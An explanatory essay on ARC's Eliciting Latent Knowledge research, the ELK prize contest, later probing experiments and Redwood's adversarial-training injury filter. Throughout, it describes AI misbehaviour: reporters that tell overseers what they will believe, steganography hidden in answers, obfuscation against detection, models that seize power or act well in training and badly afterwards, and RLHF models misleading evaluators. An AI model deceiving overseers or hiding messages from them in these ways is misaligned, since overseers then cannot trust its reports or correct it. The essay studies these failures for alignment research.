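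The builder could have answered that people with assistants can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts this as a legitimate reply but finds no way to support it. The counterexample defeats the builder only because a solution must be competitive, which rules out spending unlimited amounts on automated science.

In the last of these attempts, the builder uses imitative generalisation. A computer searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the footage best, rather than waiting for scientists to find it. People then adopt the new net, use it to operate the vault and label the results.

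The breaker answered that the best net might have no part that stands for a diamond or a robber. Someone using it could predict the footage and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. They compare the mismatch to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. We could run the code and watch ourselves on the screen without knowing which parts of the program were people.

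The researchers thought that people might eventually find the right correspondence, perhaps after a few years of study, and see at once that it was right. But they had no procedure that would recognise it for any net the breaker might propose, so they still had a model that predicted well and no reliable way to question it. They did have a more exact problem, which was how to match the parts of one Bayes net to the parts of another. They couldn't say whether this accounted for 5 percent or 50 percent of what remained of ELK.

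### Penalties on the reporter

Better data had not separated the two reporters, so the builder tried to make training favour the translator even when both gave the same answers. One way to do this is with a regulariser, which penalises some feature of the network during training, such as its complexity. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning.

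The breaker responded by enlarging the predictor. The definitions get longer as its net grows, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size. To show that such stories could be made exact, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" works one out in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the complete pattern of cells for every object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be simpler than the translator.

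Another proposal was to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. An honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait to learn whether the footage will reveal the theft, for instance because a screen over the lens later tears. The breaker imagined a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and then steals it only if nobody will find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be stolen. A reporter that stops at the first good argument that the diamond is safe, or that people will think so, can then answer sooner than an honest one.

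Other rounds ended less decisively. The builder suggested limiting computing time, which might favor the translator because it can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The breaker replied that the inference needed for the training examples might be easy, but the authors couldn't rule out a set of examples hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage. The builder also suggested checking whether a reporter's answers were consistent across many situations. The breaker replied that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, an argument the authors call "very far from watertight".

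These rounds are a better test of the success criterion than the earlier ones, in which a bad reporter clearly matched the good one on all the data and the winner was obvious. Here the outcome depended on how much computation each reporter would need, and the breaker had a reason for doubt but no calculation to support it. The authors were encouraged because it no longer seemed clear to them that ELK contained a fundamental difficulty, but the game had not shown whether those strategies worked.

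### Recognising a failure without defining knowledge

ELK is about what a model knows, and nobody has a precise definition of knowledge for a neural network. Christiano and colleagues avoid the need for one by setting three conditions for a valid counterexample:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that someone might ask to clarify the terms.
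- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question concerns something concrete, and that the case is a typical one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake meets all three. The predictor foresees what the camera will show because it has accounted for the swap, and it can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room". A thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would not be a valid counterexample, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same diamond. A model that gave odd answers about miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, would not be one either, because the concept is too vague for most statements about it to be clearly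 wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also gives a longer list of signs that a model knows something. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and the model should make better predictions because of that link. The paper doesn't present the list as a definition. A builder could still argue that a model showing every sign didn't really know the answer, and people would have to judge whether the builder was right.

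Semantic security gave cryptographers an exact definition, and they could then prove that a scheme met it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" predicts the reverse order for its own problem, with a formal definition coming only after a solution. When a reader asked about ambiguous cases, ARC replied that it was more comfortable using its definitions to judge a counterexample than offering them as formal statements. It acknowledged that exact definitions might be very useful for finding a solution, even if they weren't needed to see that the current proposals failed.

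The conditions work as long as every proposal fails badly, but they are less useful for recognising success. If a strategy's only failures were debatable, the judges would have no rule for deciding whether those failures count. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" replies that such a strategy would already be a very promising step.

### What the game offers in place of experiments

Many machine-learning researchers distrust theoretical work on alignment because it has no good way to show that an idea is wrong. Christiano and colleagues share much of this worry and think that progress needs something like proof or experiment, a role they intend the game to fill. They argue that the game is quick and covers problems that current models are too weak to show, and that it also narrows the search by aiming at a more ambitious goal.

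The report supports the claim about speed, since it works through nine strategies without training a network. It also gives some support to the claim about weak models, because the kind of ontology mismatch it describes requires a predictor that understands the world much better than its users do, and nobody could have built one in 2021. The narrower search helps only if some strategy can win, and Christiano put the chance of that at perhaps 50 percent.

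Working this quickly leaves some empirical questions unanswered. ARC rejected training on easy questions without finding out whether gradient descent would produce the human simulator, which it might have learned from an experiment. When a reader suggested trying ELK on AlphaZero, a program that plays Go better than any human, ARC said it would be great to check whether the simplest strategy fails in practice. It also said its method was poorly suited to judging which techniques would help if no worst-case solution existed. It would use messier reasoning and early experiments for that.

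A worst-case test can reject strategies that might still help in an emergency. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that if a powerful AI arrived with little warning, people should train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Several parts of this approach had lost in the game. The paper argues that a reporter that fails will probably do so by saying what a person would have said, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This works only if nobody has trained the reporters to be alarming or to disagree for the sake of it.

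### How a solution would fit into a larger plan

The authors wanted a worst-case solution because they meant to use it as one part of a larger system. They explain the plan with Cakey, an AI that becomes extremely intelligent by learning to bake delicious cakes for scores from 1 to 10. Eventually it seizes power and forces everyone to give it a 10 forever. The plan is to obtain Cakey's knowledge without training Cakey, in four steps:

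1. Search for instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". Use ELK to connect them to things people care about, such as whether anyone in the simulation is alive.
3. Have people use this knowledge to score possible futures.
4. Train a new AI to bring about futures that score well.

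People can't judge the distant future directly, so the scoring relies on a chain of delegation. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, perhaps one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and chooses which to trust with the next decision. That version chooses a successor, and so on, until someone far along the chain understands enough to judge. The AI has to predict what these people would say, but the questions it answers for them are mundane, such as whether a person is safe. This is why "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" could restrict the problem to clear questions about concrete things.

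The reporter in this plan would face a wide search, which makes even a small failure rate dangerous. The benefit claimed for composition is that the plan could use a reporter that never wrongly approved a harmful future, however hard the rest of the system searched.

But the other parts had no comparable guarantee. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls its ideas rough and says ELK contains much of the difficulty but not all of it. One gap is manipulation. A brilliantly designed advertisement might lead someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years later, and asking whether they were safe or fed would not reveal it. The paper tentatively proposes comparing that person with the versions of them who saw other advertisements, nearly all of whom would think making paperclips was a bad idea. Another gap is that the AI trained in the last step might behave well in training and seek power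 afterwards. The paper expects the techniques that solve ELK to help with this too, but doesn't show how.

### What counts as plausible

Christiano and colleagues agree with the most obvious objection, that no real network will reason with a single tidy Bayes net. But they answer that assuming one is neither self-contradictory nor physically impossible, so a strategy must still work if the assumption happens to be true. They doubt that a messier network would make the problem easier, as Christiano did when he defended simplified networks in general, but they concede that a method might fail only at a larger size. One that broke down at a billion parameters in a tidy network might work up to a trillion in a messy one, because most of the messy network's parameters would not belong to any one model of the world.

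A reader raised the same objection about the human side, since people don't reason with Bayes nets either. In ARC's discussion with readers, Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's authors, answered that if the beings we wanted to protect did reason that way, we would want alignment to work for them. The reader then asked whether Bayes nets could be the worst case if real minds were messier and harder to deal with. Cotra replied that Bayes nets were only the breaker's opening choice. A builder who found a strategy that worked for them would win the round, and the breaker could then propose something more complicated.

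This is a good defence of using Bayes nets to reject strategies, since one simple counterexample is enough to refute a method that is supposed to work everywhere. Passing the test gives a method much less support. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges this and proposes testing a winning strategy against messier models, probably with experiments eventually.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't admit every possible story, though. It excludes a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana", because the authors think realistic regularisation would prevent it. Both this reporter and the human simulator could fit the training data perfectly, but only the human simulator counts as a counterexample, because of the authors' view about what training is likely to produce. They had hoped to make the method independent of such views, but choosing the stories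 still takes some judgement about how networks learn.

A commenter on *My research methodology* had already asked how strict the method was, and set out a scale with five levels of caution. At the lowest level, developers are satisfied if they can explain how a scheme would work. At the second, they have looked for failures and don't think failure is the most likely outcome. Christiano's method was at the third, which requires that nobody can think of a plausible failure. The fourth, "ordinary paranoia", requires that nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure. The strictest level adds a written argument for safety with concrete premises, each very likely to be true. The commenter pointed out that the strictness of the third level depends on what counts as "plausible". If almost anything counts, it becomes ordinary paranoia, and if only likely stories count, it becomes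 the second level.

Christiano accepted that plausibility was a matter of degree and said he didn't see much difference between his level and ordinary paranoia. He saw no need to draw a firm line, because researchers could keep removing the most plausible remaining failure until only obviously implausible ones were left. They might then try to write an argument that no failure story was possible, though he expected researchers to rely increasingly on experiments.

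His answer makes sense as a way to choose what to work on next, since researchers can address the worst problem they know about without a fixed threshold. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether a method is safe to use, because two groups could agree on every detail of a story and still disagree about whether it was implausible enough to ignore.

Christiano told Rohin Shah that a failure story counts as plausible until someone shows otherwise, which led to the same difficulty. Shah later pointed out that one story seems to fit every algorithm. In it, the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in all the circumstances they did consider, and the rule fails when the overlooked one occurs. Nobody can think of everything, so if the standard for plausibility is low enough, this story would defeat any proposal.

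Christiano replied that he starts from much the same story but then tries to say what the model has learned and why that leads it to kill people. He may then challenge the story by arguing that some other model would do better in training or be easier to learn. If the story holds up against a limited number of such challenges, he accepts it. He can't fill in a billion parameters one at a time, so he has to decide when to stop, which he agreed "involves discretion". Shah said they didn't really disagree about the method, but he didn't feel able to apply it himself.

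## The prize contest for the SmartVault problem and later experiments

Shah had doubts about applying the method himself, which raises the question of whether anyone outside ARC could use it. ARC gathered some evidence on this in January and February 2022, when it offered prizes for new ELK strategies. Entrants had to work to the criterion ARC used to judge them.

### The rules

Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entry could win money without being a full solution. It earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would have to add something new to the test case to defeat it. An idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC offered sums in between for promising ideas it already knew and for entries that came with new counterexamples.

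ARC listed the features that a test case could have, and a strategy had to work even if all of them were present at once. For example, the predictor's Bayes net could be arbitrarily larger than the human one. Translating between the two could take any amount of computation, while simulating a person took little. No later action would reveal some kinds of tampering. Entrants could also argue that one of these features was impossible or that two of them contradicted each other.

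ARC told entrants how the breaker would usually respond. If a strategy trains a model to minimise some penalty, the breaker supposes that the model deliberately picks its answers to minimise it, regardless of what the designer hoped for. ARC doubted that better data alone could solve the problem and was most interested in strategies that involved looking inside the network. It offered to comment by email on rough outlines. It also warned that the rules weren't fully precise and that prizes were at its discretion.

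The contest's criterion was easier to apply than the one in Christiano's essay because entrants could check a strategy against a finite list of published failures, whereas nobody can check a strategy against every plausible failure. The contest could therefore show whether people were able to play the game, but not whether they would recognise a solution.

### Who entered and who won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 prize. In an early round, 25 people submitted 30 proposals, and eight of those people shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

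The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and entrants converged on the same ideas more than it had expected. This convergence suggests that the game is well defined enough for people working separately to find the same moves. The evidence is weaker, though, because the entrants all started from the same long document, which suggested many of those moves.

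Some of the winners also already had ties to researchers in the field. Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman both won prizes, and Christiano and colleagues had thanked them for comments on the original report. Shah advised a winning team, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar. One participant who was ineligible for the money spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would otherwise have earned $15,000. This person wasn't excited about any of them as progress on alignment but felt able, by the end, to find fault with details of the ELK report, so some people can evidently learn the method in a few days.

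### How the winning ideas failed

The largest group of winners tried to make the reporter informative. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look identical on camera, so a designer might reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker responds with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that a person would find consistent with the footage, then answers as if that story were true. Its answers vary a great deal but reveal nothing about the diamond.

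The winners in this group required the variation to be useful. They proposed training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output), and rewarding the reporter when the second AI succeeded. The breaker's counterexample was steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. A reporter that can phrase each of ten answers in two equivalent ways can send any of 1,024 messages without changing what the answers mean.

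Entrants could block this by allowing only a few answers and checking them for consistency. The breaker then had to hide the message in facts that nobody could check. ARC gave the example of events on the dark side of the moon, which a designer can exclude by asking only relevant questions. The details of a possible burglary are harder to exclude, because many different details would fit the footage from a camera that someone may have tampered with.

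ARC in effect graded proposals by how pessimistic an assumption was needed to defeat them. It gave honourable mentions to those that simple steganography could break, because it thought such channels were essentially always available. Prizes went to proposals that forced the breaker to use the harder version, whose availability ARC considered a substantive extra assumption about the world.

Another group limited what the reporter could read. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, while the translator needs the earlier calculations that led to it, so a penalty on reading too many activations might separate them. The breaker's answer depended on who chose the activations:

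- If the reporter chooses, it will sometimes need fewer activations to learn what people will believe than to learn what is true, as in the story of the thief who rigs the camera first.
- If the designer fixes them in advance, the predictor might keep its knowledge as a list of sentences in a private language. Where it stores a fact could depend on what else it noticed and in what order, so no fixed set of activations would reliably contain the diamond.
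- If they are chosen at random, nearly every set large enough for the translator might also be enough for the simulator.

Sam Marks won a prize for an idea about continuity. For example, a thief might burgle the room ten times, each time putting up a screen that shows a false picture of it. Putting up the screen takes a second the first time, half a second the next, and so on, until the tenth time is so quick that it falls between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth burglaries are almost the same, but the human simulator reports a theft in the ninth and a safe diamond in the tenth. A designer could penalise reporters whose answers jump like this when the predictor's state has barely changed. But if the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its state and reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

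Three entries proposed growing the predictor in small steps and adjusting the reporter after each one. A simple predictor might be easy to translate honestly, and each later adjustment might be easier to make than a switch to simulating a human. ARC connected this with a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

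In the counterexample, the predictor develops a second way of predicting and at first gives it little weight. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might go from tracking cells to tracking moving patterns. The honest reporter then needs a complete new translation at once, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new method alone. Whether the reporter answered honestly about a fact would then depend on how the predictor represented it. This is one of the more useful scenarios from the contest because it describes how an honest system could become partly dishonest without any sudden change in what it can do.

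### Whether people agreed about the verdicts

ARC admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and made mistakes it didn't have time to correct. In one case it couldn't say whether a counterexample was new, because it had the same structure as a published one but wasn't technically the same. In another, entrants had proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could answer questions but no longer revealed what a person would see. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that worked by simulating a human, but ARC wasn't sure that any real computer could run it.

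Some entrants disputed ARC's reasoning in public. One had proposed training a model to generate the predictor's activations from a question and its answer. To answer a new question, the system would choose the answer that made the actual activations most likely. The entrant argued that steganography couldn't defeat this, because the model scores best by reproducing the true distribution and adding codes would lower its score. An ARC researcher first replied to a different version of the idea, having looked at another of the entrant's submissions. After the entrant gave more detail, the researcher agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than the ones steganography could break, and sketched a new counterexample without making it formal.

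Several entrants suggested recognising a human simulator by its resemblance to other models of human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator might be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it to another task, and pointed to a cryptographic technique that would do this in the extreme case. A critic cited estimates that an obfuscated version of a standard encryption function would take up 18 petabytes and need about 272 years to run. The ARC researcher answered that obfuscation multiplies the computation a program needs by a constant factor, whereas the breaker can make honest translation require any amount of computation. If obfuscation makes a program a trillion times slower, the breaker can choose a predictor for which honest translation takes two trillion times as long as simulating a person.

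The critic accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules but still expected that, in practice, one network could learn to read another. The two agreed on the verdict despite disagreeing about real networks, which is good evidence that the criterion can settle arguments. It also suggests that a verdict may reveal little about the systems people build.

### The forecasts

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why ELK is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at 50 percent, and the chance of progress within a year that would change the whole picture at 25 percent.

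After the contest, an ARC researcher thought the organisation was still on track. The researcher said that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not uncovered a fundamental obstacle. The researcher now put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three, and expected ARC to continue until someone showed that its basic intuitions were wrong or a long time passed without tangible progress.

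No strategy from the contest solved the problem. ARC then turned to formalising explanations of what networks do, hoping to identify inputs on which a network may behave abnormally. It presented this as the most promising approach to the same agenda, so it had neither solved ELK nor given up on it as impossible. One of its researchers, who first interned at ARC in 2022, later described its progress in 2025 as the fastest since then.

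Read strictly, the forecast for 2022 failed, because ARC had neither a solution nor an accepted explanation of the difficulty. But the wording also allows a looser reading, in which ARC's new approach counts as significant progress, and perhaps as the change of picture to which Christiano had given a 25 percent chance. The 50 percent estimate is even harder to score, since a solution may exist that nobody has found. ARC's method is meant to give a clear criterion for judging strategies, but ARC had no equally clear way to judge a year of research.

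### What trained models do

Experiments can't test the SmartVault scenario directly, because they need questions with known answers and models that people can check. They can still show whether networks contain knowledge that their outputs don't reflect, and whether simple methods recover it.

Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to assign the statements probabilities p₊ and p₋. The probe saw no correct answers. It learned by minimising

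(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the right-hand term is zero when the probe gives one of the statements a probability of zero. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percent more accurate than the models' own answers. It remained accurate when the researchers prompted the models to answer wrongly.

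The formula doesn't refer to truth, though. Suppose a probe gives probability 1 to whatever someone called Alice believes and 0 to the opposite. Its penalty is (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0, which is a perfect score. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this and then produced the failure in practice. When they added Alice's opinion to the text of film reviews, probes tended to detect her opinion instead of whether the review was favourable.

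Christiano and colleagues had anticipated this kind of failure, warning that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. They had called their argument far from watertight, but a real probe later failed in the way they described. The experimenters had put Alice's opinion in the text themselves, so the result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen unprompted.

Labels help a lot. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

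The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it was trained on. If the scores in the two contexts were 0.95 and 0.55, for example, recovering 89 percent of the gap would raise the lower score to about 0.91, and recovering 75 percent would raise it to 0.85. A separate detector for unusual internal activity flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

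This experiment resembles the training on easy questions that ARC had rejected in theory, and it mostly worked. However, the models had to keep the right answers available for prompts without "Bob", and the researchers knew what those answers were. A predictor that reasons in concepts no human has may be harder to read.

A later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), studied models trained to keep secrets, including one that concealed a word such as "gold". The model rarely revealed the word when researchers wrote the opening of its reply or asked for the word in another language, but it did so far more often when they combined the two methods. Training had probably suppressed the English word but not its translations. The combined method therefore relies on an accident of how the researchers trained the model, and more thorough training could stop it from working.

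Other researchers have changed the reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of using an outside decoder to interpret its activations. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on three open models with at most 70 billion parameters, using quirky models and 817 questions that tempt language models to repeat popular falsehoods. It counts elicitation as successful when the answer matches the known truth. This measure is sensible, but it excludes the questions ELK is about, which are those people can't already answer.

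### Has anyone seen a human simulator?

A clear case would need a reporter trained on correct answers, a later situation that misleads people, and evidence that the network contained the correct information. None of the experiments above has all three, though some related work has found parts of the pattern.

Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. GPT-4 outperformed this supervisor, which it could not have done by merely simulating it and copying its mistakes. With an extra training term that rewarded confidence, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, though still short of what it could do with correct labels. So gradient descent produced neither a pure simulator nor a fully honest translator. Human supervisors may be a harder case, because language models learn from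 text full of human mistakes and so get practice at predicting them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward function stands in for human approval. Human evaluators with only a few minutes per item then judged answers from before and after the training. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Evaluators accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on a reading task and 18 points more often on a programming task. This is the expected result if training favours whatever people will believe. But a model can give a persuasive wrong answer without knowing the right one, so the result does not meet ARC's conditions for a valid counterexample. The stories ARC worked out on paper correctly identified a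 pressure in training, but these experiments leave open whether that pressure produces the specific reporter ARC described.

### The price of ignoring regularities

ARC concedes that its method may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models, and the experiments with quirky models give a possible example of such structure. In the contest, ARC dismissed reporters that read a fixed set of activations, because a predictor might store each fact in an unpredictable place. Mallen and colleagues found that simple probes could usually read a model's knowledge from its middle layers regardless of the model's output, so the facts were in a predictable enough place for those models and questions.

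A critic had made the same complaint in general terms after the contest. The critic argued that training data never fully determine what a model learns, so any solution has to rely on something about the structure of real models, which a strategy required to work for every model cannot do. The quirky results support this argument for present models. They also give ARC some reason for caution, since the probe recovered less of the gap on harder questions, and ELK concerns questions harder than any in the experiment.

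Experimenters have returned to an idea that ARC set aside. Some contest entries proposed training a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful evaluators, each labelled by its place in the series, and then asking it to imitate one far beyond the last. ARC objected that the model would probably learn how the actual labels arose, and would behave badly when given a label that this process could never have produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a language model under several standards of oversight and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator.

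ARC's counterexample suggests how to test this, though it doesn't show that this will fail. Researchers could hold back their best evaluators during training, ask the model to answer at their level, and check its answers to the questions that every evaluator in the training data got wrong.

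## A classifier trained to have no failures

ELK is about judging actions that people don't understand. Even if overseers judge every action correctly, an AI can still be dangerous if it behaves well while they are in control and then badly in a situation that never came up in training. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano calls these the two big drivers of risk. He worked mostly on judging actions, but he had proposed an experiment on rare failures to Redwood Research, a nonprofit on whose board he sat. Redwood set out to train a system that never failed, so its experiment shows how a worst-case target affects work with real networks instead of stories.

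### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano (2021) made much the same distinction in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that what matters is average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. An AI that drafts routine letters might qualify, since one bad letter does little harm and developers can correct a bad habit before the harm adds up. An AI that could take over its own training process in an afternoon would not qualify, because it could do so before developers retrained it.

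The formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain on what has happened. The goal is for the AI's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times

ρk√T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10, the delay is 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. The permitted loss over a million decisions is then $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. Like other limits on total regret, this one does not protect against a single fatal decision.

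Christiano argues that a good training objective is nearly enough to reach this goal. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and makes aligned decisions ever after. If y_t is the AI's actual output and y*_t is the aligned one, then

total loss = the sum over t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

Each term measures the harm from one decision alone, so training that makes these harms small on average also makes the total small. When the inputs change, the AI may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it and limits the harm done while it adjusts. The mathematical guarantee for gradient descent applies only to convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano replies that if gradient descent misses the best network, the aligned and unaligned models both perform worse.

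Christiano started with a problem about a model's average performance across the decisions it faces, but he still applied worst-case reasoning, because he wanted a training method that would achieve good average performance however networks turned out to learn. He chose this subproblem because it let him evaluate proposals cleanly. He could instead have assumed that the AI was "trying" to follow its objective, but nobody can define that precisely for inputs unlike the training data. The low-stakes assumption is about the world around the AI, so a researcher can't satisfy it by assuming something convenient about the network.

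An AI can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, things can still go badly wrong, a little at a time. A later reader of his post thought existing techniques were good enough to consider this half of alignment solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to doubt this. People could still check the models of its time by reviewing their work directly, so success with those models reveals little about models whose work is too complex to review.

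### Combining the two halves

In a high-stakes situation, one decision can be catastrophic, so a good average is not enough. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a Redwood paper, describes this half of the problem. It assumes that developers have an oversight process that can safely detect a catastrophe in any new example but may be too expensive to run on everything the AI does. For example, developers might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the deployed system produces hundreds of millions.

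The plan for combining the halves then has three steps:

1. Work on the low-stakes half produces an overseer that can judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out.
2. Developers look for inputs, including simulated ones, on which the model proposes a catastrophic action. The overseer recognises it, and the developers train the model not to propose it. This is adversarial training.
3. When they can find no more such inputs, they deploy the model and keep retraining it on its ordinary decisions.

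If the search in step 2 succeeds completely, the deployed model never does anything irreversible between rounds of retraining, as the low-stakes assumption requires. Redwood worked on the assumption that techniques that drastically reduced the risk in each half would also do so when combined.

For this to hold, the overseer has to judge unusual cases correctly as well as typical ones, because the search deliberately produces strange inputs. If the overseer mistakes some catastrophes for harmless actions, adversarial training will leave that behavior in place or even reward it. The low-stakes goal does not include this guarantee, because it covers only average performance on decisions that actually arise. Christiano expected a good objective to resemble a good specification for adversarial training, but this was only a hope.

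The model must avoid catastrophe on every input it will meet, including inputs that reveal that training is over. Even a small failure rate may be too high. If a system produces 100 million outputs and one in a million is catastrophic, its developers should expect 100 catastrophes. They would need a rate of about one in ten billion for a 99 percent chance of none.

### The injury filter

As a stand-in for catastrophe, Redwood needed a failure that people could easily recognise but nobody could define with a formula, and it chose physical injury in fiction. The system received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury to any character.

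Ziegler and colleagues built the system from two networks. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction generated sentences, and a much smaller classifier estimated the probability that each one contained an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and generated another. A failure was a sentence that contained an injury but that the classifier let through.

Christiano wanted as close to zero failures as possible. He aimed for 10 to 30 "nines" of reliability, where 99.99 percent is four nines. Ten nines is a failure rate of one in ten billion, as in the example above.

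The initial training set contained 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a story excerpt and a continuation. Contractors marked them as injurious, harmless or unsure, and the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious. Three rounds of attacks followed:

- Contractors wrote injurious snippets of their own while watching the classifier's score, and submitted those that it rated as safe. These added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
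- Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased the successful snippets, which added 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the enlarged collection. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

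The attackers could write any continuation, even one the story model would almost never produce. This made attacks easier, but Redwood wanted the filter to work in unusual situations too. A deceptive AI might behave differently once something triggered it, and developers might not be able to foresee the trigger.

### What three rounds of attacks achieved

The researchers found that they could be very cautious without making the stories worse. They set the threshold at a score of about 0.2 percent, which rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets and 50 to 60 percent of the sentences proposed during filtering. People who compared the final system's sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered ones 49.4 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss.

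In this task, strict filtering was compatible with good average performance. One likely reason is that a story can continue in many ways, most of them harmless. A system that has to give one particular answer has less freedom to discard risky answers. The filter also required more computation, since the story model had to propose roughly two sentences or more for each one the filter kept. Redwood suggested that developers could avoid most of this extra computation by training the story model itself to avoid injuries, but it didn't build such a version.

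The adversarial training had less effect. The researchers collected 100,033 new snippets to measure ordinary reliability, and 2,447 of them contained injuries. They also timed contractors as they looked for failures.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
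| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training. The failures also seemed milder, although only one researcher rated them, using ten snippets per classifier. A typical later failure only implied an injury or mentioned one indirectly. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the extra training probably left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

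A doubling is small compared with the goal. Raising the time from 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about twelve more doublings, and Redwood needed three rounds of attacks to get one. A reader complained that he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and Ziegler agreed that he too had wanted more. Ziegler blamed the classifier's size and the small number of attack examples, and thought the team had improved its attacks more than its defences.

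### Redwood's second look

Redwood later judged the project more harshly and said its first announcement had been too positive in tone. It had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but had fallen well short. Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate.

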